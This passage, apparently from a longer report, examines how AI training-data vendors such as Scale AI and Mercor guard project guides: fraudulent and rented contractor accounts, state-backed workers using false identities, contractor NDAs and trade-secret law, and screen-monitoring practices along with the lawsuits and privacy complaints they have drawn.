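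For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers posed as buyers and sellers of Outlier accounts. One seller offered them a European account for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. They sent the $70, then another $30 for an extra he insisted on. He asked for $50 more, and they never received an account. Another contact, who wanted to open an account in a reporter's name, boasted of getting ten false accounts a day ready for work. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they did not learn whether the account would have passed.

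The reporters then advertised for someone to do the work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings. On an account paying $35 an hour, the worker would get $14 and the owner would get $21 without working. Six people, all from Kenya, discussed the offer with them, and one said that the owner of a Canadian account already gave him half. AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many were Kenyan because Remotasks had operated in Kenya on a large scale until it shut down there in March 2024. If so, Scale's withdrawal had left many people who knew the work but could no longer get it under their own names.

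Sellers in a market full of swindles have good reason to exaggerate, so 100 Facebook groups could contain far fewer working accounts than they advertise. The workers' evidence is better. A man in Nairobi, whom AlgorithmWatch calls Jonathan, sent the reporters images from an Italian account he said he had been using, with dates and project names. He was only trying to prove his experience to a possible employer, but he gave the project names to a stranger who had advertised on Facebook. Any confidentiality agreement for that account would have been in another person's name.

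Another contact, Mugo, said he ran a team of workers in Kenya and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He said his team could handle subjects including maths, physics, chemistry and general AI. AlgorithmWatch doubted his claim to be a project lead at Remotasks, so the rest of his story may be inflated too. If it is roughly true, it undermines the main benefit of dividing up the work. In the earlier invented project of 2,000 tasks, where each writer sees 1%, 40 writers would together see about 33% of the tasks if they drew them at random, or 40% if no two saw the same one. Someone trying to collect those tasks from 40 separate people would have to find them all and persuade them to talk, but a manager with 40 accounts would already have access. Assigning chemists only to chemistry would not help if the same manager also had the physicists' logins.

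### What identity checks find and miss

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain who was doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must first pass identity verification and that it also watches for signs of fraud while people work. This does not necessarily contradict the queue manager's complaint to Inc. that there were no background checks. The manager was describing an earlier period, and checking that a passport is genuine does not verify a person's degree or criminal record.

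The monitoring after sign-up evidently catches some people. Mugo could not work out how his accounts had been detected. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning significantly more people and investigating the groups on Facebook.

Stricter checks can also reject more honest applicants than false ones, because honest applicants are far more numerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them use a false or borrowed identity. A check catches 90% of the false applicants and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. The vendor then rejects 90 false applicants and 198 genuine ones, so more than two thirds of the people it turns away have done nothing wrong. Ten false applicants still get in, and each receives the project guide. Scale's lists of contractors it had "mistakenly banned" suggest that such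 errors happened in practice.

Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to get past the company's identity checks and work there. Several people told Forbes of this suspicion, but no one has published evidence to confirm it.

The same article describes a fraud that no identity check would have stopped, because the people recruited were real. Former employees said the manager in charge of Mercor's work for Anthropic had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Colleagues noticed only when payments to contractors on several projects came to more than Mercor had billed Anthropic. Mercor said it recovered the money and customers lost nothing. The relatives may never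 have looked at a task, but the case shows how much depends on the vendor's staff, who can put anyone they like on a project.

### State-backed workers under false names

Most people who rent an account want better pay, but governments worry about a smaller group who may have other aims. On 31 July 2026, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, issued a joint warning about North Korean IT workers. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), says that these workers take remote jobs under other people's identities, often through online work platforms. They send their wages home to fund weapons programmes, and some have also stolen sensitive information.

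*PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes one such network. Its operators, probably based in China, maintained at least 22 invented identities. One group of them applied to more than 1,100 companies, and Recorded Future considers it highly likely that the operators held jobs at ten or more organisations. At least one of these was an AI company, where an operator worked as "Patrick". He had Patrick's email and Slack open while being interviewed elsewhere as "Michael Brown". The operators recorded their video calls, including one employer's internal meetings. They may have needed the recordings only to keep up with the work, but copies of those meetings ended up outside the company.

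They also offered freelance programmers 10% of the earnings to use their accounts. Bird and Schepers found the same arrangement in the Outlier groups, though account owners there received a larger share. A vendor that discovers a rented account therefore cannot tell from the arrangement alone whether the worker is a Kenyan graduate excluded by a country ban or an employee of a foreign government.

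None of these investigations reports that a state-backed worker stole training tasks or a project guide from a vendor. The concern rests on what such workers have accessed elsewhere. BISI's *North Korea Uses AI-Generated Workers to Infiltrate European Firms* cites a US case in which one of these schemes led to unauthorised access to export-controlled technical data at a defence contractor. The think tank argues that AI jobs are especially sensitive because they can give access to training data and a company's methods for developing its models. That inference seems reasonable, although a worker whose main task is to earn wages has a motive to stay employed and avoid attention.

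Zorz (2026), in *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data*, reports the best figures on how far such applicants get. Over a year, the security company Material Security counted 2,429 suspected false identities that contacted the organisations it monitors. Of these, 1,100 reached an interview or a later stage and 27 reached onboarding, when a company sends an offer letter, runs a background check or sets up equipment. That is about one in 90 of all applicants and one in 41 of those who reached an interview. Material sells security services, and it has not proved in each case that the identity was false. Some applicants may also have failed for ordinary reasons, without anyone suspecting them.

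These were mostly applications for engineering jobs, and employers usually vet engineers more closely than vendors vet contractors. Mercor's generalists, for instance, faced a three-minute AI interview and a short test. Vendors also take on many more people. Material's rate of one in 90 can't be applied to Mercor or Scale, but there is little reason to expect their rates to be lower.

Checks that continue after hiring can make up for some of this. The Korea Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms* describes an AI start-up that hired a man who had passed its interviews. The day after he started, the company received an alert that his internet address matched a site linked to North Korean operations, and it dismissed him that day. A man in Texas confirmed the suspicion when he called to ask why he had received a welcome package. The new hire had access for only about a day, but someone who joins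 a task-writing project can read the whole guide in less time than that.

The joint alert recommends that work platforms review documents strictly and require in-person interviews. For a vendor, time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. At $100 per interview (an invented figure), checking the 30,000 people Mercor hired in 2025 would have cost $3 million, less than the company now pays its contractors in a day. But Katya's first project ended two days after she joined it, and a vendor that needs several hundred specialists within days will not want to wait for each of them to visit an office. It could instead check people once, when they join the marketplace, and use the result for every later project. That would work much better against invented identities than against rented accounts, which require repeated checks that the same person is still using the account.

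Vendors could also share information about suspicious applicants. Of the 27 suspected applicants who reached onboarding in Material's data, 18 were pursuing jobs at other organisations at the same time, which no single employer could have seen from its own records. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what would most improve AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second in importance. Vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities is also among the paper's priority areas but did not make the top ten.

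The damage a false hire can do depends heavily on who can open the employer's files. Material examined four companies where a suspected false applicant had reached onboarding within the previous 30 days. One held about 15 million files of source code and shared almost none of them beyond their owners, so a new hire would have found very little. Another had about 400,000 files containing Social Security numbers, and 68% of those were open to every account in the company or to anyone with a link. Zorz points out that a login would have been enough to reach them. A vendor that restricts its documents as the first company did can confine a false contributor to one project and its guide.

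## Contractors who showed ChatGPT review guides to reporters, and what an NDA can forbid

Even when only a project's members can open a document, any of them can show it to someone else. In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), about a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, users' prompts and the system for rating answers, and had talked to someone who works with the prompts. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on more documents and on interviews with three contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects, two of them for Mercor. None of the three had permission to speak to the press. Neither article identifies who supplied the documents, which could have come from a contractor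 or from a vendor's own staff.

### What the guides revealed about post-training

A Lily reviewer picks a task from a dashboard, reads what a user wrote to ChatGPT, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several of ChatGPT's answers. The summary probably helps show whether the reviewer understood the request. One guide describes an excellent answer as accurate, clear, natural and "appropriately warm". According to the documents, contractors were also training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person.

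A competitor would have learned little from the article. Rating several answers to the same prompt is a standard part of post-training, and Cox notes that Anthropic confirmed it uses human review too. Flattery was also a well-known problem, since lawsuits had already alleged that an earlier ChatGPT model contributed to several suicides by being too agreeable. The complete guide would be more useful, especially if it explains how to tell warmth from flattery in borderline cases, but Cox published only short extracts. The articles do not reveal how OpenAI uses the ratings in training, how much weight each rating carries or whether the project improved ChatGPT, and the reviewers probably don't know.

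The second article revealed how reviewers detect chatbot-written work, which the vendor wanted to hide even from other contractors. Reviewers had instructions to judge the overall pattern and never to explain their suspicions, because people who know the signs can avoid them. Cox lists some of the signs, including repetitive wording, chatbot-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. One document indicates that a project can have more than 10,000 contractors, and any of them can now read that list. Such a leak can damage a lab's training data even if no competitor uses it.

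In reply, OpenAI told Cox that a version of its Privacy Filter model looks for and removes personal information before reviewers see a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the model that the filter makes mistakes. Reviewers do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person may live. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and that it pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Meta, which had faced similar questions a year earlier, told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, though it lets those on personalisation projects see some of it.

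### A contractor agreement, clause by clause

Mercor has its contractors sign a Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement along with their terms of work. Some other companies publish their agreements in full. HumanSignal's *Contractor Terms of Use*, for example, covers people who label data and do similar tasks for the company's customers. The terms of the Dutch vendor Toloka (2026) differ from HumanSignal's on several points.

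HumanSignal treats almost everything on a project as confidential: the material it and its customers provide, the work contractors produce, and even their questions and comments. Contractors may use this information only to do their tasks and may not copy or share it without permission. Their promise of confidentiality also benefits any third party that entrusted material to HumanSignal, which could help a lab enforce it without having signed anything with the contractor. HumanSignal also bans pasting task content into outside AI systems, as the retail expert in Dzieza's article did with Copilot and ChatGPT. Toloka lists task guidelines and customers' identities as confidential.

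Toloka's contractors must keep information confidential for as long as they have an account and for five years afterwards, or indefinitely if it is personal data. HumanSignal's confidentiality clause has no end date. Five years is long enough to protect a list of a model's weaknesses, which goes out of date within months. A fixed term is riskier for a grading rule that stays useful, because some US courts have ruled that information stops being a trade secret once the promise to protect it expires.

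When the work ends, HumanSignal's contractors must return all confidential material and permanently delete any copies, including those in the cloud. The company cannot easily check whether they have deleted copies from their own computers. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which apply to all of Scale AI's contractor platforms, ban printing project material, emailing it to oneself, saving it on a personal device and keeping any record of it outside Scale's systems.

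HumanSignal owns the finished work, along with any "know-how" and ideas contractors develop while doing it. Toloka also claims the techniques and processes contractors create, either for itself or for its customer, but lets them keep knowledge they already had or developed independently. A tax lawyer would keep their knowledge of tax, but if they invented a better way to write tax rubrics during a project, Toloka or its customer would own the method, at least under Toloka's terms.

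Toloka and HumanSignal both let contractors work for anyone else, and Toloka expressly includes its competitors. The likely reason is employment law. Companies do not have to give independent contractors employee benefits, but forbidding them to take other work makes them look more like employees. HumanSignal also has contractors confirm that they already run an independent trade or business of the same kind, which is close to part of California's legal test for contractor status. A vendor that wanted its experts to work for nobody else might have to employ them.

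Mercor's *Worker Terms of Service*, in a version online in September 2025, contain a narrower restriction. For two years after leaving, workers may not work for any company Mercor introduced them to unless Mercor agrees. This mainly protects Mercor's business by stopping labs from hiring its experts directly. The clause does not stop workers from joining a rival lab that Mercor never introduced them to. Codenames make it hard to obey, since someone like Katya cannot tell which company to avoid.

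If a contractor breaks the agreement, HumanSignal can withhold payment for the affected tasks, close the account and seek an injunction ordering the contractor to stop. It can also require the contractor to cover losses from claims that result from the breach. HumanSignal limits its own liability to what it paid the contractor over the previous year, or $1,000 if it paid nothing, but does not limit what the contractor might owe. Most disputes go to private arbitration, and the parties must keep the result confidential. Each case therefore does little to warn other contractors, who will seldom hear that a colleague had to pay.

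### When a project guide is a trade secret

A contract mainly binds the people who agreed to it. A vendor or lab that wants to sue a competitor for using a leaked guide therefore usually relies on trade-secret law. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

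A project guide could meet the second condition if it would save a competitor weeks of trial and error. It can still meet the first if 10,000 people read it, provided all of them have promised to keep it confidential, because the law requires reasonable measures, which need not be perfect. A court would also consider whether the vendor marked the guide as confidential, restricted it to people on the project and removed their access when they left.

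An owner can weaken its own claim by sharing documents too openly, as Scale AI did with its Google Docs. Scale would have had to argue that it took reasonable care of manuals that anyone with the link could read. Its contractors' promises would have helped, but a stranger who received the link had promised nothing and might not have known that the manual was confidential. The lab could have a problem too, since Google could have guarded its own copy of a manual carefully and still faced the argument that it had lost the secret by giving it to a careless vendor.

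The Act prohibits acquiring a trade secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading someone to break a promise of confidentiality. It also prohibits using or disclosing a secret if you know, or have reason to know, that it came from such a breach. It allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a competitor may study a lab's released models for signs of what the lab trained them to do, or read a vendor's job advertisements for clues about the next project. The competitor may also use whatever 404 Media printed, once the information is generally known, although the unpublished parts of the guides could remain secret.

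A court can order a company to stop using a secret and to pay the owner's losses, plus any gains the company made from the secret that are not already counted in those losses. If the company acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award additional damages of up to twice that amount.

### Why skill stays with the worker

Trade-secret law does not give an employer ownership of a worker's general skill, even if the worker acquired it on the job. If it did, people would have fewer places to work after every job, and the most experienced would be the most restricted. An expert who gets better at writing training tasks for one client may therefore use that skill for the next.

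OpenAI, Scale and Mercor all have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California protects this freedom more strongly than most US states. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it stops anyone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court struck down an agreement that barred a departing tax manager from serving some of his former clients for 18 months. Mercor's two-year clause looks similar. But Edwards was an employee, and in 2020 the same court gave businesses more room to restrict each other by contract, so the result for an independent contractor is less certain.

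A confidentiality clause can also be too broad to enforce. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce terms so broad that a former employee could not have worked in his field without breaking them. California law governs HumanSignal's agreement, which claims the know-how contractors develop on its tasks. If HumanSignal used that claim to stop someone from writing good rubrics elsewhere, a court would probably object for the same reason.

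Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge also may not bar someone from taking a new job, and may set conditions on the job only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what the person knows. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive has a test for secrecy much like the American one and a similar limit. It gives companies no ground for restricting employees' use of experience and skills they acquired honestly in the normal course of their work. Because the directive refers to employees, its protection for freelancers is less certain.

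### What contractors may report

The Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection extends to secrets included in court filings under seal. HumanSignal describes this immunity in its terms. A company that leaves such a notice out of a contractor's confidentiality agreement cannot recover the extra damages or its legal fees from that contractor, because the Act counts contractors and consultants as employees for this purpose.

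The list does not include talking to a journalist, so the immunity would not cover the contractors who spoke to Cox. Suppose a Lily reviewer believed OpenAI had broken European privacy law by failing to tell users about the human reviewers. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that whoever collects personal data must inform people before passing it on. The reviewer could safely show the guide to a lawyer and ask whether the ruling applied. Sending it to Italy's privacy regulator would be riskier under American law, since the immunity appears to cover only American officials. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive partly fills this gap by protecting self-employed people who tell the authorities about breaches of EU law in certain fields, including data protection. It also protects people who go to the press, but usually only if the authorities have failed to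 act or there is a special danger.

The American immunity covers claims under trade-secret law. It does not expressly stop a vendor from suing for breach of contract, although courts are often unwilling to enforce a promise to conceal a crime. HumanSignal's terms avoid the problem by allowing contractors to contact US government agencies without telling the company. Toloka's confidentiality clause is stricter and makes an exception only for information that the law requires contractors to give to a public agency on request.

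California's SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, is unlikely to help task writers. It forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, but that group includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who writes chemistry tasks through a vendor is not the lab's employee and does not normally have that responsibility. If they became worried that the tasks were teaching a model to make weapons, the federal immunity would allow them to report a suspected crime confidentially, but neither law would require the vendor to keep them on the project afterwards.

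### Four things a contractor might do

Copying a project guide breaks every agreement that bans copying, even if the contractor never shows the guide to anyone. If the vendor has restricted access to the guide, it may well be a trade secret too. The copy also gives the vendor evidence to show a court, which it would not have if the contractor had only remembered the contents.

Toloka, Outlier and Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* all forbid contractors to name the client. Mercor's policies also ban posting screenshots and repeating questions that others on the project asked, though contractors may mention on LinkedIn that they wrote coding problems that models could not solve. A trade-secret claim over the client's name would be much weaker than a contract claim. The Information has already named Mercor's top customers, so a contractor who mentions having worked for OpenAI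 tells a competitor very little. The news that OpenAI has just ordered thousands of organic chemistry tasks would tell it more and could qualify as a trade secret.

**Describing a rubric style from memory** is the hardest case. Relying on memory is not in itself a defence. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that a client list could be a trade secret even though a former employee had memorised it. Whether an NDA can forbid the description depends on what the contractor describes. Anyone may repeat the rule that each criterion should test a single fact, because Mercor published it in its accounting paper.

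Scattergunning is the trick of giving several answers in the hope that one is right. A contractor who told a competitor how Mercor had fixed the problem might have been disclosing a trade secret before Mercor published its findings, but not afterward. Contractors may not keep up with what vendors publish, though, and someone who has worked for three vendors may not remember whose guide a rule came from.

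HumanSignal and Toloka both allow a contractor to write better rubrics for a competitor, provided the contractor writes new ones and does not reuse the old ones or the confidential material behind them. The competitor still benefits from practice that the first lab paid for. The contractor would breach confidentiality by telling the competitor's project manager how the last client dealt with hedged answers. HumanSignal also forbids contractors to apply confidential information in their own work, even without disclosing it, but an outsider looking at the finished rubric could seldom tell whether a good criterion came from a confidential guide or from ordinary experience.

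### Why the threat of damages deters so little

A vendor has to find the source of a leak before it can sue. The Decoder describes a report that OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT for this. The system looks for internal files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

That method works much better for documents that few people have seen. Cox quoted from a Lily guide but, to protect sources, declined to quote any users' prompts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 reviewers have the guide and five of them, chosen at random, see each prompt. Quoting a single prompt would narrow the suspects to five, while quoting the guide would leave all 500. If an article quoted two prompts from the same source, there is about a 97% chance that no other reviewer would have seen both. The guide is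 one of the most useful documents to a competitor, but it is also among the hardest to trace because every reviewer has it.

Even if a vendor identifies the contractor who leaked a guide, it may collect little in damages because the contractor may have little money. Suppose someone offers a contractor $5,000 for a guide, the chance of getting caught is 5%, and a court could collect at most $3,000 from the contractor. The expected loss from damages is then 5% of $3,000, or $150, whether the court awards $10,000 or $10 million. For the expected loss to match the offer, the vendor would need to be able to collect $100,000.

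Losing future work may matter more. If the contractor would also lose $30,000 of income from the vendor, the expected loss rises by $1,500 but stays well below the $5,000 on offer. These figures fit a generalist with few savings. A lawyer or doctor may have a house and a professional licence to lose, so the threat is stronger for many of the best-paid experts.

Damages are harder to collect from a contractor who lives abroad. Most countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. But a vendor that won an award against someone in Nairobi would still have to pay lawyers there, and the case could easily cost more than the contractor owns. If the person worked on a rented account, the agreement would not be in their name. Vendors also have commercial reasons not to sue, since a court case could draw clients' attention to the leak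 and expose weaknesses in the vendor's security.

The ban on using chatbots gives some idea of how well contractors obey a rule that vendors enforce. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Reviewers look for signs of it in the work. Yet one contractor said people did it "all the time", and that many had lost their jobs. Another described turning to AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be the resulting termination letter. Giving a guide to a reporter leaves no such signs in the work, so fear of dismissal should deter it even less. But most contractors have nothing to gain from a leak, whereas a chatbot can save them time on every task.

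### What an NDA still achieves

An NDA can stop people from sharing material openly, even if it doesn't stop a determined leaker. The three contractors on OpenAI projects spoke to Cox anonymously, and none could safely have posted a guide online under their own name. A competitor that wants the guides therefore has to find a contractor willing to take a risk, and may get only part of what it wants. Without NDAs, contractors might share guides as casually as job applicants share interview questions, and a competitor could collect them with a web search.

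An NDA also helps the owner act against a competitor, which usually has far more money than the contractor. It is often the first evidence that the owner took reasonable measures to protect a secret, and it gives the competitor reason to know that a contractor has no right to hand over a guide. A lawsuit can force the competitor to produce emails and files that show where its guide came from. When Scale sued Mercor in 2025 in a case about a former executive, not a task writer, Mercor offered to have the disputed files destroyed, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*. A large American lab has good reason to refuse a stolen guide, because it would save little compared with what it could lose from a lawsuit or an order to stop using the resulting tasks. A company that American courts can't reach in practice faces less of this risk.

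A lab can face the same liability if it asks its contractors for too much. In January 2026, Storyboard18 covered reports that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real files from their previous jobs. OpenAI told them to remove confidential and personal information first and provided a tool for doing so. Legal experts warned that this relied on the contractors to recognise what was confidential. If a consultant left a former client's pricing strategy in a spreadsheet, OpenAI could train on that client's trade secret. OpenAI could cite its instructions in its defence, but the client could argue that a lab asking for real work files has reason to expect that some will contain secrets.

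## Screen monitoring at Mercor and Scale AI

A vendor can enforce an NDA only if it notices when someone breaks it, and recording contractors' screens is one way to do that. Scale AI acknowledges recording screens on some projects, and contractors say Mercor required it. The recordings also help a vendor check that people worked the hours they billed. But many contractors use their own computers, so software that records their work on a project may also capture their bank account, their day job and their work for other labs.

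### What monitoring software records

The most thorough method is monitoring software that the contractor installs, such as Insightful (formerly Workpuls). It records which application is in use and for how long, takes periodic screenshots, and sends everything to a server where the vendor's managers can review it. A manager might see that someone spent 40 minutes in the task editor and 10 in ChatGPT.

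Scale monitors screens with a browser-based tool. Contributors switch it on themselves and choose which screen or window to share. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises Scale's notice about the tool, dated 19 August 2026. Scale takes an image about once a minute and sometimes records video, which can show other tabs, notifications and personal material. The tool cannot use the webcam or microphone, and it captures typing only if the text appears on the screen. Scale deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. It may keep video for 90 days, with some exceptions.

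Scripts in the vendor's web pages can also record what visitors do. A session-replay script sends each click, cursor movement and keystroke to a server, which can use them to rebuild the visit as a video. The website's owner can usually mask sensitive text. An advertising tracker, or pixel, collects less, typically the page's address and an identifier for the visitor.

| Method | What it can record | Who may receive it |
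|---|---|---|
| Installed program, such as Insightful | Use of every application, and images of the whole screen | The vendor and, according to plaintiffs, Mercor's clients |
| Screen sharing through the browser | Images or video of whatever the contractor shares | The vendor |
| Scripts in web pages | Clicks, typing and page details, but only on pages that carry the script | Outside analytics and advertising companies |

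### The suits against Mercor

Workers objected to Mercor's monitoring before the data theft of March 2026 drew attention to it. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes an October 2025 lawsuit that accuses Mercor and OpenAI of wrongly treating AI trainers as independent contractors and of installing intrusive monitoring software on their personal computers.

In the Wall Street Journal article *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, Bindley (2026) counted at least seven class actions after the theft. At least two of them include detailed claims about Insightful. In Texas, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran allege that the program took screenshots at random during work sessions. They say it captured other people's source code, medical data and privileged messages with lawyers. They also allege that Mercor sold, licensed or otherwise provided the captured data to unnamed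 AI companies, which used it to train models.

The other case is *Ananthula v. Mercor*, which contractors filed in California on 21 April. Law in Action's *How Stealing Does Look Like*, which reprints parts of Bindley's article, describes the claims of one plaintiff, David Bevvino-Berv, who used to work at Goldman Sachs. He says Insightful captured his use of his bank account, his health-insurance portals and around 240 other applications, and that nobody clearly told him it would record anything beyond his work for Mercor. The figure of 240 could come from a log of application names, which would show that he visited his bank but not his balance. Screenshots could also show the balance. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by one of the law firms that brought the case, mentions screenshots from personal devices.

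Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with its clients. A client might want a few screenshots as proof that it is paying for real work, but using them as training data would be much more serious. Recordings of a banker building a financial model could help a lab teach an agent to do the same. That makes the Texas allegation plausible, but it is not evidence that Mercor supplied such recordings.

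PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that Mercor told the Journal it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the suits and complies with all relevant laws. The published statement is a general denial that does not address Insightful. Anthropic declined to comment to the Journal, and OpenAI did not respond.

As of April, no court had found any defendant liable, and ComplianceHub.Wiki expected the parties to ask judges to combine some of the California cases. No ruling on the monitoring claims was known as of early December. Bevvino-Berv's claim should be among the easier to test, because Insightful's records would show which applications it logged.

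### The complaints against Scale AI

The European privacy group noyb published its accusations against Scale in October 2026, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. With three partner organisations, it filed two complaints in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, all under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. By noyb's count, Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, but it could have tracked far fewer of them.

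Most of the tracking claims concern scripts in Outlier's web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting, reports up to 19 trackers. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the recorded data could be turned into a video of an entire work session. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes the Dutch and French complaints. In the Dutch case, a worker recorded their computer's network traffic on 22 May 2026 and found connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google, the session-replay company Fullstory and others. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing, with network requests every few seconds.

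DiPLab helped noyb with the complaints, so its findings are not independent of them. Still, a network recording is better evidence than a worker's recollection, because a regulator can repeat the test. The recording shows which companies a computer contacted, but it may not show what they kept or whether anyone watched the replay.

The complaints are about workers' privacy, but the trackers could also expose labs' confidential projects. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports noyb's allegation that pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while freelancers were training AI. Facebook's owner, Meta, competes with OpenAI and Google, both of which noyb lists as Scale customers. If a page's address contained a project's codename, Meta could in principle learn who was working on a rival's project and when. A replay of someone reading a project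 guide could contain the guide's text, unless Scale had masked it. Nobody has shown that either happened, but a lab that uses Outlier has good reason to ask whether they did.

Scale called the accusations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. It also said that it needs the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately, and that it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

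Scale's documents support part of this reply. The July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) already told contributors that Outlier shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing, and a policy from March 2026 repeats this. Scale therefore disclosed the general practice, but regulators will have to decide whether it was lawful and whether the disclosure covered tracking during paid work.

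Scale's notice on screen monitoring gives its legal basis as the company's "legitimate interests", not contributors' consent, which complicates the claim that they agree to being monitored. Under the GDPR, Scale must weigh those interests against the rights of the people it records. Consent would be hard to defend because the law requires people to give it freely, and contributors who refuse monitoring can't do paid work on projects that require it, though they can still work on others. Scale can reasonably cite protecting a client's secrets as a reason to record screens, but that doesn't justify an advertising pixel, which does nothing to keep a task secret.

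When Popular AI wrote about the complaints on 3 November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing, and noyb's announcement gave no date for a decision.

### What a screenshot every minute can catch

Periodic screenshots are good at catching habits and poor at catching single acts. If a tool takes one image every 60 seconds, and a contractor opens a forbidden chatbot for 20 seconds without knowing when the next image is due, the chance of catching it is 20/60, or one in three. Someone who does this six times in a shift has a 91% chance of appearing in at least one image:

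1 − (1 − 1/3)^6 ≈ 0.91

Copying in bulk also leaves traces. Opening 300 task files for ten seconds each would take 50 minutes and show up in about 50 images. Downloading all 300 at once might take only a few seconds and fall between two images. The vendor could detect such a download more reliably through its file server, which can log every file that each account opens or downloads without recording anything else on the contractor's computer.

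People can't examine all the images, so software has to check some of them. According to its notice, Scale can suspend an account or withhold payment based on automated detection, in severe cases after a single image. That should deter contributors who want to keep the job. But the software may not be able to distinguish a chatbot window opened for the task from one opened for a private question.

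Screenshots and server logs cannot show what a contractor remembers, because memorising the project guide looks the same as reading it for work. They also cannot detect a phone photographing the screen, or a second laptop on which the contractor retypes the task. Scale's tool would miss both because it has no access to the webcam. Turning on the webcam might catch a careless person holding up a phone, but it would also film people in their homes. Monitoring, like dividing the work, protects the short guide much less than it protects a large collection of tasks.

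Deleting images quickly also limits their use in tracing a leak. If a reporter publishes part of a guide a month after receiving it, Scale will normally have deleted the images from the day the reporter received it. Keeping images for a year would help an investigation but would leave far more for a thief to take.

### Removals for using AI tools

Vendors seem to enforce the ban on AI tools more often than any other rule. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that two of the three contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to 404 Media said people had lost their work for breaking the ban. One said it was "pretty much the one thing" that would get someone removed quickly, and that Slack channels fill up with posts asking whether a piece of work is AI.

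Reviewers can spot the signs in the submission and its timing without seeing the contractor's screen, so the removals are not evidence that screen monitoring works. They are also little help in estimating how many people get away with it, because reviewers can count only those they catch.

Labs ban chatbots mainly because they are paying for human judgment, but pasting a task into a chatbot also discloses it to the company that runs the chatbot. The contractor may paste part of the project guide as well, since the chatbot needs the rules to write an acceptable rubric. According to International Business Times, OpenAI can train on conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. If a contractor on an OpenAI project used ChatGPT, the material would go back to the client, though perhaps to a different part of the company. If the project were for Anthropic, it would go to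 a competitor. A contractor who knows only a codename can't tell whether the material is going to the client or a competitor.

No one at OpenAI is likely to notice a single task pasted into ChatGPT, given the enormous number of conversations, but the task could still enter a training set. If hundreds of contractors on the same project used the same chatbot, the chatbot's developer could end up with much of the project, though it would have to search for the material to learn anything about its rival's plans.

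Reviewers on the OpenAI projects may not use Grammarly, AI translation or AI detectors such as GPTZero. The stated reason for banning detectors is that they are unreliable. But the rule also protects secrets, because online detectors and grammar checkers receive whatever a reviewer pastes into them. Scale advised its supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, which would send clients' training material to an outside company.

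### A new store of secrets

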